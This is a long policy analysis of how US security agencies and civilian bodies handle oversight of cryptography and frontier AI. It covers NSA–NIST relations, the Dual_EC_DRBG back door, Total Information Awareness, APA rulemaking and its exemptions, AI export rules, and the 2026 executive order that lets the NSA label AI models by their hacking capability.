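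Socolar conceded that the memorandum did not legally bind the Commerce Secretary and that strong leadership might make its wording unimportant. That leadership did not appear. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) gives mostly practical reasons. The NSA had the cryptographers, while NIST's computer security division was underfunded for decades. Kammer, whose parents had both worked for the NSA, also cared deeply about protecting national security and law enforcement interests in cryptography. The NSA's members of the working group won several disputes with NIST's members, and hardly any outsiders knew that NIST's staff had objected.

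The Clipper chip was an encryption device for which government agencies would hold copies of the keys. NIST invited public comment on making it a federal standard. Of the 320 comments, 318 opposed the proposal, but NIST approved it anyway in February 1994.

The 1989 memorandum is an excellent example of what Huysmans describes. In it, two agencies agreed to terms that weakened an Act of Congress without amending it. The auditors read the memorandum and testified about it within about six weeks, but the agencies kept it in force until 2010 because Congress held a hearing and then did nothing that would make them change it.

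NIST did better when it stopped depending on the NSA for expertise. In 1997 it announced a public competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 designs and published attacks on one another's work. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and the NSA later approved it for protecting classified data. Kostyuk and Landau describe the competition as a model of openness. It also gave NIST, a small civilian agency, far more expertise than it could have hired.

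### A back door in a public standard

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so computers use generators to produce numbers that look random. The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006.

The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of one coordinate of the result, *s*Q, as its output. It then multiplies P by *s* and uses a coordinate of that point, *s*P, as its next secret number.

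This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose the person who chose them picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q. From the output, she can recover *s*Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator held back. Multiplying by *d* gives her *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which gives her the next secret number. She can then predict everything the generator will produce, including other people's encryption keys. Nobody can do this without knowing *d*, and looking at P and Q does not reveal it.

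The NSA supplied P and Q. It first took the algorithm to the American National Standards Institute and the International Organization for Standardization. High membership fees kept most universities out of the American body, and only national standards bodies could join the international one. Kostyuk and Landau argue that these restrictions let the NSA avoid early examination by academic cryptographers. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the American drafts were not available to the public and that NIST and NSA employees did most of the work.

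Members of the American drafting group, which included NIST, knew by 2005 that whoever chose the algorithm's points might be able to predict its output. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was biased, which should have disqualified any random-number generator. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly demonstrated how a back door could work. The NSA answered that users could choose their own points, but NIST's testing programme required products to include the original ones. When the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the matter in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret relationship between the points and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

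In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Suspicion immediately fell on the algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG. Within five days NIST reopened the standard for comment, and that month it advised people to stop using the algorithm. NIST proposed removing it in April 2014 and did so in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. The mathematics had already been public for six years, but the leak added evidence about the NSA's intentions, which no open standards process could have produced.

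NIST also asked for an outside review. Seven experts wrote individual assessments for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, and found no sign that NIST had known. NIST had no experts in this kind of curve on its staff at the time. It had asked itself whether it believed there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one. Felten also noted that discarding more of the output would have removed the bias and closed the possible back door. The NSA had argued that this fix was unnecessary.

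The committee recommended that NIST hire more experts, develop standards through open competitions where appropriate, and become able to reject the NSA's advice. It told NIST's managers to seek changes where required contact with the NSA hindered independent work. It did not recommend ending that contact, which can be useful. Felten credited the NSA with improving both the Data Encryption Standard and a later standard for checking that data is intact, although the agency had also pushed for a shorter and weaker key in the Data Encryption Standard.

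The review showed the limits of how far a civilian body can account for joint work with a security agency. NIST was candid with the experts about its own mistakes, but it could not at first give them its correspondence with the NSA, because the NSA was still reviewing it for release. Nobody from the NSA, which had supplied the algorithm, attended the main meeting, so the experts could question only NIST, which had accepted it.

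Congress was partly responsible for the arrangement. A 2002 law on federal information security required NIST to coordinate with the NSA, and a privacy lawyer quoted in Nextgov's *Is FISMA why NSA influenced NIST?* (2013) said a subtle change in its wording had made NSA influence easier. In 2010 the two agencies replaced their old memorandum. The passage Felten quoted from the new one no longer included the 60-day appeal process, but the joint group still reviewed NIST's techniques before publication for consistency with national security. In June 2014 Representative Alan Grayson proposed barring spending on consultation between the agencies, Access Now reported. By then a leaked document had already led NIST to start changing its procedures, which the 1989 hearing had not done.

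### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to search records of everyday transactions, such as travel and purchases, for patterns that might reveal preparations for a terrorist attack. John Poindexter, whose 1986 directive had helped provoke the Computer Security Act, led the programme.

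After press reports in autumn 2002, privacy groups on the left and right campaigned against DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme. Early in 2003 Congress made further funding conditional on a report about the programme's effects on civil liberties. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer senators learned that the office running it, headed by John Poindexter, was also planning a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and Poindexter resigned. In September Congress cut off the programme's funding in the defence appropriations act.

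Mark Salter, a Canadian scholar of security, analysed the episode in a 2011 chapter, "When Securitization Fails". He chose it as a hard case because a counter-terrorism programme so soon after the attacks of September 2001 should have been easy to justify. He separates questions that the Copenhagen School tends to treat as one, including whether an audience accepts the threat, whether it accepts the proposed solution, and whether officials receive new powers. Americans largely accepted that terrorism was a grave threat, but not that the government should therefore search everyone's records. This distinction is useful for AI policy because a legislator can believe that frontier models are dangerous and still reject a particular way of controlling them.

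But parts of the programme survived. The act that ended its funding exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, described in a classified annex. The act allowed these tools to be used only in lawful military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two important parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. The prototype system meant to tie the tools together had become "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks had become "Topsail".

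At a Senate hearing that February, Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition in 2003, asked intelligence officials whether projects from the programme had continued elsewhere. General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said he would answer in closed session.

Congress authorised the surviving tools, and the exception appears in the published law. Members with access to the annex could learn which tools it covered and had put limits on how agencies could use them. The public, though, had good reason to think that the programme was over, and the people who had campaigned against it could no longer see what remained. For Salter's analysis, this means that the same policy can fail before one audience and succeed before another. It also means that a legislature can keep some control of a programme while voters lose the ability to judge how well it does so.

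### Why Congress sometimes succeeded

Congress was most effective when it had a document to argue about. Legislators could read NSDD-145 aloud to the officials who administered it, and DARPA had described Total Information Awareness in public. Congress had nothing comparable for Dual_EC_DRBG until Snowden's leak, because the published standard did not show how the NSA had chosen the points. But the 1989 memorandum shows that a visible document was not enough by itself.

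It also helped when a well-funded, organised group stood to lose. Glickman's first bill failed while the dispute was about which agency should do what, but his second passed after database companies and banks decided that the NSA threatened their business. The 1989 memorandum met no comparable campaign because its effects came later and in closed meetings. The opponents of Total Information Awareness were mostly defending privacy rather than profits, which suggests that the interest need not be commercial so long as it is organised.

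Finally, Congress needed another agency to do the work. In 1987 it could choose the civilian bureau, which had already published an encryption standard. No civilian agency was ready to take over Total Information Awareness, so members who wanted to keep some of its tools left them with the intelligence agencies. A civilian agency also needed enough expertise to use its legal authority. NIST could have rejected Dual_EC_DRBG, but it lacked the expertise to trust its own judgment over the NSA's. By contrast, in the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, it could rely on cryptographers around the world.

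These are only a few cases, and politics may explain the most successful one. Between Glickman's two bills, Poindexter resigned over the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Democrats also won control of the Senate. A weakened White House may have conceded in 1987 what it would have fought to keep a year earlier. Politics probably affected the timing, but NIST's lack of cryptographers better explains why the victory eroded after 1989, since Democrats still controlled both houses then.

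Organised opposition may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for AI. Order 14409 has been published, and CAISI is a civilian body with some of the relevant skills. But the database companies of 1987 had strong reasons to fight the NSA, while an AI developer may value the agency's goodwill or a place for its customers among the trusted partners. The hospitals and small firms that would suffer if a model were misjudged are less likely to know that any judgment has been made.

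## What does notice-and-comment rulemaking give the public, and how much AI policy has used it?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 US statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them, normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments from anyone. This warns people such as hospital managers about a government decision before it takes effect. The agency then has to answer the significant comments and be ready to defend the result in court. This notice-and-comment procedure is the obvious civilian alternative to a classified test, but it has played only a small part in frontier AI policy. The Commerce Department began the procedure for an important AI rule in 2024 and never finished it. In 2025 the department issued another rule before asking for comments.

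### From proposal to court

If the Commerce Department set the threshold for dangerous AI models by ordinary rulemaking, it would first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving the proposed threshold and the law that authorises it. Courts usually expect an agency to disclose the main data behind a proposal too, so outsiders could learn which test the department meant to use and how existing models had scored. This step provides information, the first of Bovens's conditions.

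The department would then take comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. A university laboratory might show that the test gives a high score to a harmless model because the model has seen the questions before. The APA requires the department to consider the comments, and courts have read this as a duty to answer any comment that would affect the outcome if it were right. The department would therefore have to change the test or explain why it had not. This is Bovens's debate in writing, and each side usually gets one turn. The final rule must include a statement of its basis and purpose, which can run to hundreds of pages because officials write it with a lawsuit in mind.

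Lawsuits allow courts to judge a rule and impose consequences. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue 2026) explains that a company harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to set the rule aside as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or as going beyond what Congress authorised. Judges look at the record the agency had when it decided, so its lawyers can't defend the rule with new reasons later. The leading case, from 1983, concerned the car-safety regulator, which had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The regulator had to reconsider. Agencies therefore need good reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one. Court review also distinguishes rulemaking from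 consultation, such as NIST's request for comments on its draft testing method.

The best democratic argument for notice-and-comment rulemaking is that it makes up for votes that a legislature can't hold, even though the judges who review rules are unelected and commenters represent only themselves. Migala (2023) counted 3,168 rules that federal agencies issued in 2022. Congress delegates those decisions, and the APA requires agencies to give reasons that a court can test against Congress's instructions. Agencies don't have to do what commenters want. For example, NIST approved the Clipper chip even though nearly everyone who wrote in opposed it.

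### Ways around the procedure

Congress put several exemptions into the APA. One, as Donohue notes, lifts the rulemaking requirements wherever a rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function". This exemption applies based on the function, not the agency, so a civilian department can use it when dealing with foreign affairs.

An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must state this finding and its reasons in the rule. For example, if inspectors found cracks in an airliner's wings, the aviation regulator could use this exception to ground it without first taking comments for a month.

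A third exemption covers "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", usually called guidance. In theory guidance binds nobody outside the agency, but a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may treat it much like a rule. Donohue notes that the Defense Department has also exempted guidance on military, foreign affairs and national security functions from its internal procedures for guidance.

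Presidents have the most freedom because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the APA does not cover the president's own actions. Courts can review whether an executive order is constitutional, but not whether it is arbitrary. Lower courts have limited this exemption to cases where the president takes the final action himself, so an agency that carries out his order may still have to defend its actions in court.

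For AI, the most important exemption is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models. With two narrow exceptions, *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the officials who carry out the Act from most of the APA (sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706). Section 553 requires notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706 provide for court review, so Commerce officials who control exports need not propose a rule, answer comments or show a judge that they acted reasonably. They must still publish the rules they make, because the Act does not exempt them from section 552.

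Congress gave a small role to itself instead of the public. *Title 50, §4821* of the U.S. Code requires the president to tell one Senate committee and one House committee in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons. This gives some legislators information and a chance to ask questions, but they cannot stop a change without passing a law. The requirement covers changes to the regulations, so a letter to a single company would not obviously trigger it.

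### The argument over the security exemption

The traditional defence of exempting security work is that judges and the public don't know enough to second-guess it. In 1948 the Supreme Court said that the president has intelligence reports that "are not and ought not to be published to the world", and that courts should not overturn decisions based on reports they haven't seen. Export controls also have a practical reason for exemption, because if Commerce proposed to ban sales of a chip to some country in three months' time, buyers there would stockpile it before the ban began.

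In *National Security Rulemaking*, law professor Robert Knowles (2014) argues that the exemption was a response to totalitarian states and the Second World War, and that nothing about administrative law makes it necessary. Some security rules, such as those behind the NSA's surveillance, are secret. Agencies publish others but hide the deliberations and legal reasoning that led to them. Knowles also objects that agencies can wait until they are sued to invoke the exemption. He would require them to invoke it when they issue the rule, so the public would at least know they had chosen to skip notice and comment.

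Forty years earlier, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body that studies how agencies work, had reached a similar view. Its *Elimination of the "Military or Foreign Affairs Function" Exemption* (1973) recommended replacing the blanket exemption with one covering only matters that an executive order specifically required officials to keep secret. Agencies that needed to act quickly could still claim good cause, and ACUS wanted the statute to mention the national interest as a possible ground. Agencies could also exempt narrow classes of rules in advance if they published their reasons. ACUS pointed out that agencies could use the ordinary procedure voluntarily, without waiting for Congress.

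This proposal is persuasive because it addresses the two real difficulties, secrecy and speed, and leaves the rest of security rulemaking open to public comment. Commerce could still claim good cause to skip notice and comment when buyers might stockpile chips, but it would have to explain why that risk was serious. The NSA could keep its test questions secret while it or another agency published a proposed rule on what a high score should lead to. Congress never adopted the proposal, and the exemption is still in the statute.

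Donohue is more optimistic than Knowles about how the law works now. She finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exemption over time and that hundreds of security cases involve the APA. In 2014 a federal court held that the procedure for challenging placement on the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from aircraft, violated the APA, and the government revised the procedure. Congress has also used language borrowed from the APA to let courts review the designation of foreign terrorist organisations. In these reviews, the government can submit classified information to the judge as evidence, which is a fairly direct answer to the argument from 1948.

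Knowles and Donohue can both be right, since he focuses mainly on how agencies write security rules and she on what happens when people challenge them. But the trend she describes offers little help to a company or citizen affected by AI export controls. Courts can narrow the APA's general exemption by reading it strictly, but they have much less room to do so where Congress has listed the APA sections that do not apply.

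### The 2024 reporting rule

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their work. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. It sought comments even though the rule rested on a security law, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for keeping the armed forces supplied. BIS justified each question in the proposal by the needs of the defence industry.

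The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required anyone in the United States who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or who acquired a computing cluster above a stated speed, to notify BIS every quarter of any such activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

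BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how to store such sensitive data. Business groups focused on the schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and wanted annual ones. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked for reports once or twice a year in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). A software industry association and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, also sent comments.

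Groups worried about dangerous AI mostly wanted a stronger rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended wider reporting on safety tests, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also recommended tougher requirements. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported the computing threshold as an interim measure and asked BIS to describe more clearly what companies would have to hand over. It described the cost of complying as minimal compared with the cost of building such models.

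This was a useful argument about concrete questions, but it changed nothing. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Because the duty to answer comments comes with the final rule, BIS never had to explain to the Chamber why it wanted quarterly reports, or to the Future of Life Institute why it did not want a chip registry.

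Even if BIS had finished the rulemaking, the public would have learned little about particular models, because the Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential. BIS had also begun collecting the information before it asked for public comment, through a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024. The procedure did offer a visible threshold, 10²⁶, which anyone could argue was too high, too low or the wrong measure.

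### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued a much larger rule with much less consultation. The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, for exporting the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. It was an interim final rule, meaning it took legal effect before BIS invited comments. It became effective on 13 January 2025, two days before the Federal Register published it (BIS, 2025).

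Comments on the rule were due on 15 May, the same day most companies had to comply by, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The official count was 67 comments. The industry also had better ways to be heard. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, testified in May that her company was "happy" to see the rule go, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "winning diffusion" seemed a better aim than stopping it.

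On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would repeal and replace it. When the car-safety regulator dropped its airbag requirement, it had to justify that decision to the Supreme Court, but export law exempted Commerce from any comparable test.

Senator Elizabeth Warren tried another route, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress, which then have 60 days to use a special procedure for rejecting them. In November 2025 Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was a rule. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have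 submitted it to Congress. It accepted Commerce's argument about the repeal but not about the instruction to stop enforcement, which applied to every exporter and was not part of any process that might still change it.

The finding had few consequences. To reject a rule, Congress needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and this president had wanted to get rid of the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still legally in force, that nobody was enforcing it and that the government had five years to bring a case, leaving them to judge the risk themselves. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

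In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a replacement, already labelled as a final rule, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A new interim final rule was published and took effect on 19 November, three days after the public first saw it. It requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries. Commerce formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at about the same time (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

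In its announcement, BIS (2026) described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Accountability requires an actor who can explain the decision. BIS signed the rule but says it did not write it, so a congressional committee that called in its officials might learn little from them.

Trump's Commerce Department loosened chip controls the same way Biden's had tightened them. In January 2026, it issued a final rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), without first proposing it. Under the rule, the department judges certain chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

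### Delay and the influence of industry

Critics say rulemaking is too slow for AI, but most of the delay in both the reporting rule and the Diffusion Rule's replacement came from inside the government. Nearly 15 months after Biden's order, the department had no final reporting rule, and developers had released several generations of models by then. Public comment took only 30 days of that time. BIS took more than ten months to publish a proposal and had another three after the comments closed. The Diffusion Rule's replacement took 18 months from the press release, with no wait for comments. ACUS has long urged presidents to save White House review for the most important rules and to avoid long delays when they use it.

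The objection that notice and comment is too slow is stronger in an emergency. Commerce imposed and lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models in less time than the shortest usual comment period. If officials had been right that the models were dangerous, waiting a month for comments would have been reckless. But the good-cause exemption already lets agencies skip the comment period in such cases, as long as they give a reason.

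Another common complaint is that industry dominates the comments. Anyone may comment, but a trade association employs lawyers to follow the Federal Register, while a rural hospital does not. This seems to matter less when the subject attracts well-organised campaigners. In the comments on the reporting rule, safety groups answered the business lobby on nearly every point. It is harder to find anyone who spoke for ordinary people whose computers a dangerous model might help to attack. With the Diffusion Rule, industry dominated in a different way. Executives could testify in Congress during the comment period, and the administration announced its decision before that period ended. Such lobbying would happen under any procedure, but notice and comment at least creates a public record alongside it, and a court can examine whether the official reasons are sound.

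Agencies can also word a request for comments so that it invites only some views. In September 2025, the White House science office asked the public to identify existing rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI (OSTP, 2025). It did not ask what new rules the country might need, so people who wanted more regulation had to raise the point unprompted. Because this was a request for information, the office did not commit to proposing anything or replying to comments.

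### Policy by order and agreement

Frontier AI policy has mostly avoided rulemaking, no matter who was in charge. Biden's 2023 order included over 100 requirements for federal agencies, and its reporting requirement was unusual because it applied to private developers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effect in laws, orders and guidance. These require agencies to do things such as list their uses of AI or appoint a chief AI officer, but don't define when a model is too dangerous for a developer to release. Officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet GAO for this review, although the science office sent written feedback.

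Civilian testing of frontier models rested on voluntary agreements, which the government negotiated with each company and never put out for public comment. Trump has continued to make policy by order, first with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and then with the June 2026 order that brought in the NSA. The Congressional Research Service sees the 2026 order as continuing a federal approach built largely on voluntary evaluations and existing powers.

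The public had never had a working system of open rulemaking for frontier models, so it did not lose one in 2026, which weakens one version of the complaint about security agencies. It did lose the chance to dispute the threshold. Biden's reporting threshold was a published number, and Commerce asked people whether it was the right one. The threshold in the 2026 order is classified, so outsiders cannot debate it even informally. A later administration would also find it harder to turn a secret test into an ordinary rule than to finish a proposal that already has comments on file.

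### The European alternative

*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the American benchmark with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Parliament voted on that figure as part of the law. The European Commission can change the figure, but the Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change.

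The AI Office, a civilian part of the Commission, then had to arrange a code of practice setting out how developers could meet their duties under the Act. It appointed independent experts to chair the drafting groups. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others took part, and they could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

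The European process was more open than anything the United States has done for frontier models. But unlike a US agency under the APA, the chairs had no duty to answer each significant comment in a form that a court could review. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners saw as privileged access, so industry influence was a problem in Europe too.

The Act's open procedures also do not cover national security, which it leaves to the member states. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French government asked its intelligence service to judge new models for threats to France, those procedures would not apply. Any accountability would have to come from French law and the French parliament.

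## What did the United States hand to the NSA in 2026, and what can the public see?

Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which AI models are so good at hacking that they count as "covered frontier models". It did not let the director stop anyone from releasing such a model. The public can read the order, which the Federal Register published on 5 June 2026, three days after President Trump signed it, but the test the director uses is classified. The administration has also withheld the rules for reviewing covered models, although they are not classified.

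### Who builds the test and who applies it

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. CISA is a civilian agency that protects government networks and essential services such as power and water. The three must consult the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, who both work in the White House, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST.

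The order doesn't put anyone in charge of this group. The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the NSA as the leader. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center thinks the administration is looking to the Treasury instead, and doubts that the Treasury has the expertise. CISA ought to be a strong civilian voice, but according to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG suggests that the agency with the most experts tends to get its way in joint technical work. In this group that is probably the NSA, even though it lost some of its leaders in a purge in 2025.

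The three agencies are also supposed to determine the threshold at which a model becomes covered, but the same clause adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Literally, this applies only to the threshold. The law firms Ropes & Gray and Wilson Sonsini, which advises technology companies, think it also applies to deciding whether each model is covered. Their reading seems right, because the order names nobody else who could make that decision.

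Before deciding, the NSA's director must consult the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Secretary is not on this second list, so the director does not have to consult NIST when he applies the test to a model, although the agencies must consult it when they design the test. NIST's centre, CAISI, had more experience of testing frontier models than most of the offices he must consult.

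The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Because the test is classified, only people the government has cleared to see it can give a second opinion. The official's dual role would matter less if the test were public, because developers and academics would soon find its faults.

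### A label that developers cannot refuse

Developers can choose whether to submit a model for review before release, but they can't choose whether the NSA labels it. Christopher Koopman, who heads a think tank called the Abundance Institute, made this point in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

If a company declines to take part, the order gives the NSA no right to see its model before release. Once the company sells access, though, the NSA can presumably sign up like any other customer, run its benchmark and decide that the model is covered. The company might not find out, since the agencies only have to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for answering a developer's questions and, in section 5(c), disclaims any right that a company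 could enforce in court. Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have little ability to challenge a designation.

The label has no legal consequences under the order itself. Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can release a covered model the day after it is labeled. One could reasonably conclude from this that the order is harmless.

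But section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. These include export control, for which Wilson Sonsini calls a covered model "a strong candidate". The Commerce Department used that power against Anthropic in June, before the agencies were due to finish the benchmark. Developers deciding whether to cooperate now know that the government can use export controls against a model it dislikes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

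The label could also help a company. Some people in the industry told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" models, which would hurt developers whose models the government does not review. A covered model might therefore face a licence requirement or gain customers, and nobody outside the process can tell which is more likely.

### Thirty days with the government

Section 3(b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

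The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A developer that planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else in November would hand it to the government in early September. The banks would have October to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The order has no procedure for resolving a disagreement at the end of the 30 days, such as when government testers have not finished or think a flaw is more serious than the developer does. The Brennan Center points out that the developer could apparently go ahead anyway but would have to worry about legal and financial retaliation.

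The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Their stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might need covered models. Before the order, Anthropic alone chose the roughly 150 cyber defence organisations that got a preview of its Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense. A company owes the public no explanation of whom it picks, so involving the government could make the choice more accountable, but so far it hasn't. A hospital without early access can't find out whether officials rejected it or never considered it.

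### The framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that White House staff went through the document on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her sources said that various smaller companies attended too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises other reporting, which found that the White House had generally left out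 smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts may be true of different meetings, but the three companies that commented on the draft were among the largest developers.

The public knows some of the framework's contents because people at the briefings talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would substantially restrict a company's use of its best unreleased model for its own work during that month. Officials also asked for models that were nearly ready for release. The NSA's director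 is responsible for the label, but several officials, not a single agency, would carry out the review, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad one.

The most important term is "closed-source", which excludes open models, whose files anyone can download and modify. The order based the threshold on hacking ability, which doesn't depend on whether people can download the model. If anything, an open model is riskier, since its developer can't take it back after release. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Chinese companies submit their models, but the NSA could have labelled those models without anyone's consent.

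There may be good reasons to leave open models out. Reviewing them could discourage American companies from releasing any, for instance, and many researchers and small firms depend on them. But officials decided which dangers the government would look for in a document they did not publish, and legislators might well have wanted to debate that decision.

Outsiders have tried to obtain the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The White House science office gave it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked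 out nearly everything except the names of two participants, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. The nonprofit then reached an agreement with the government about the request, but the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

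### The NSA as judge and customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wanted access to all models "and we're going to take advantage of that". DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name any company that had joined the voluntary review, and his remarks did not establish that the review was fully operational.

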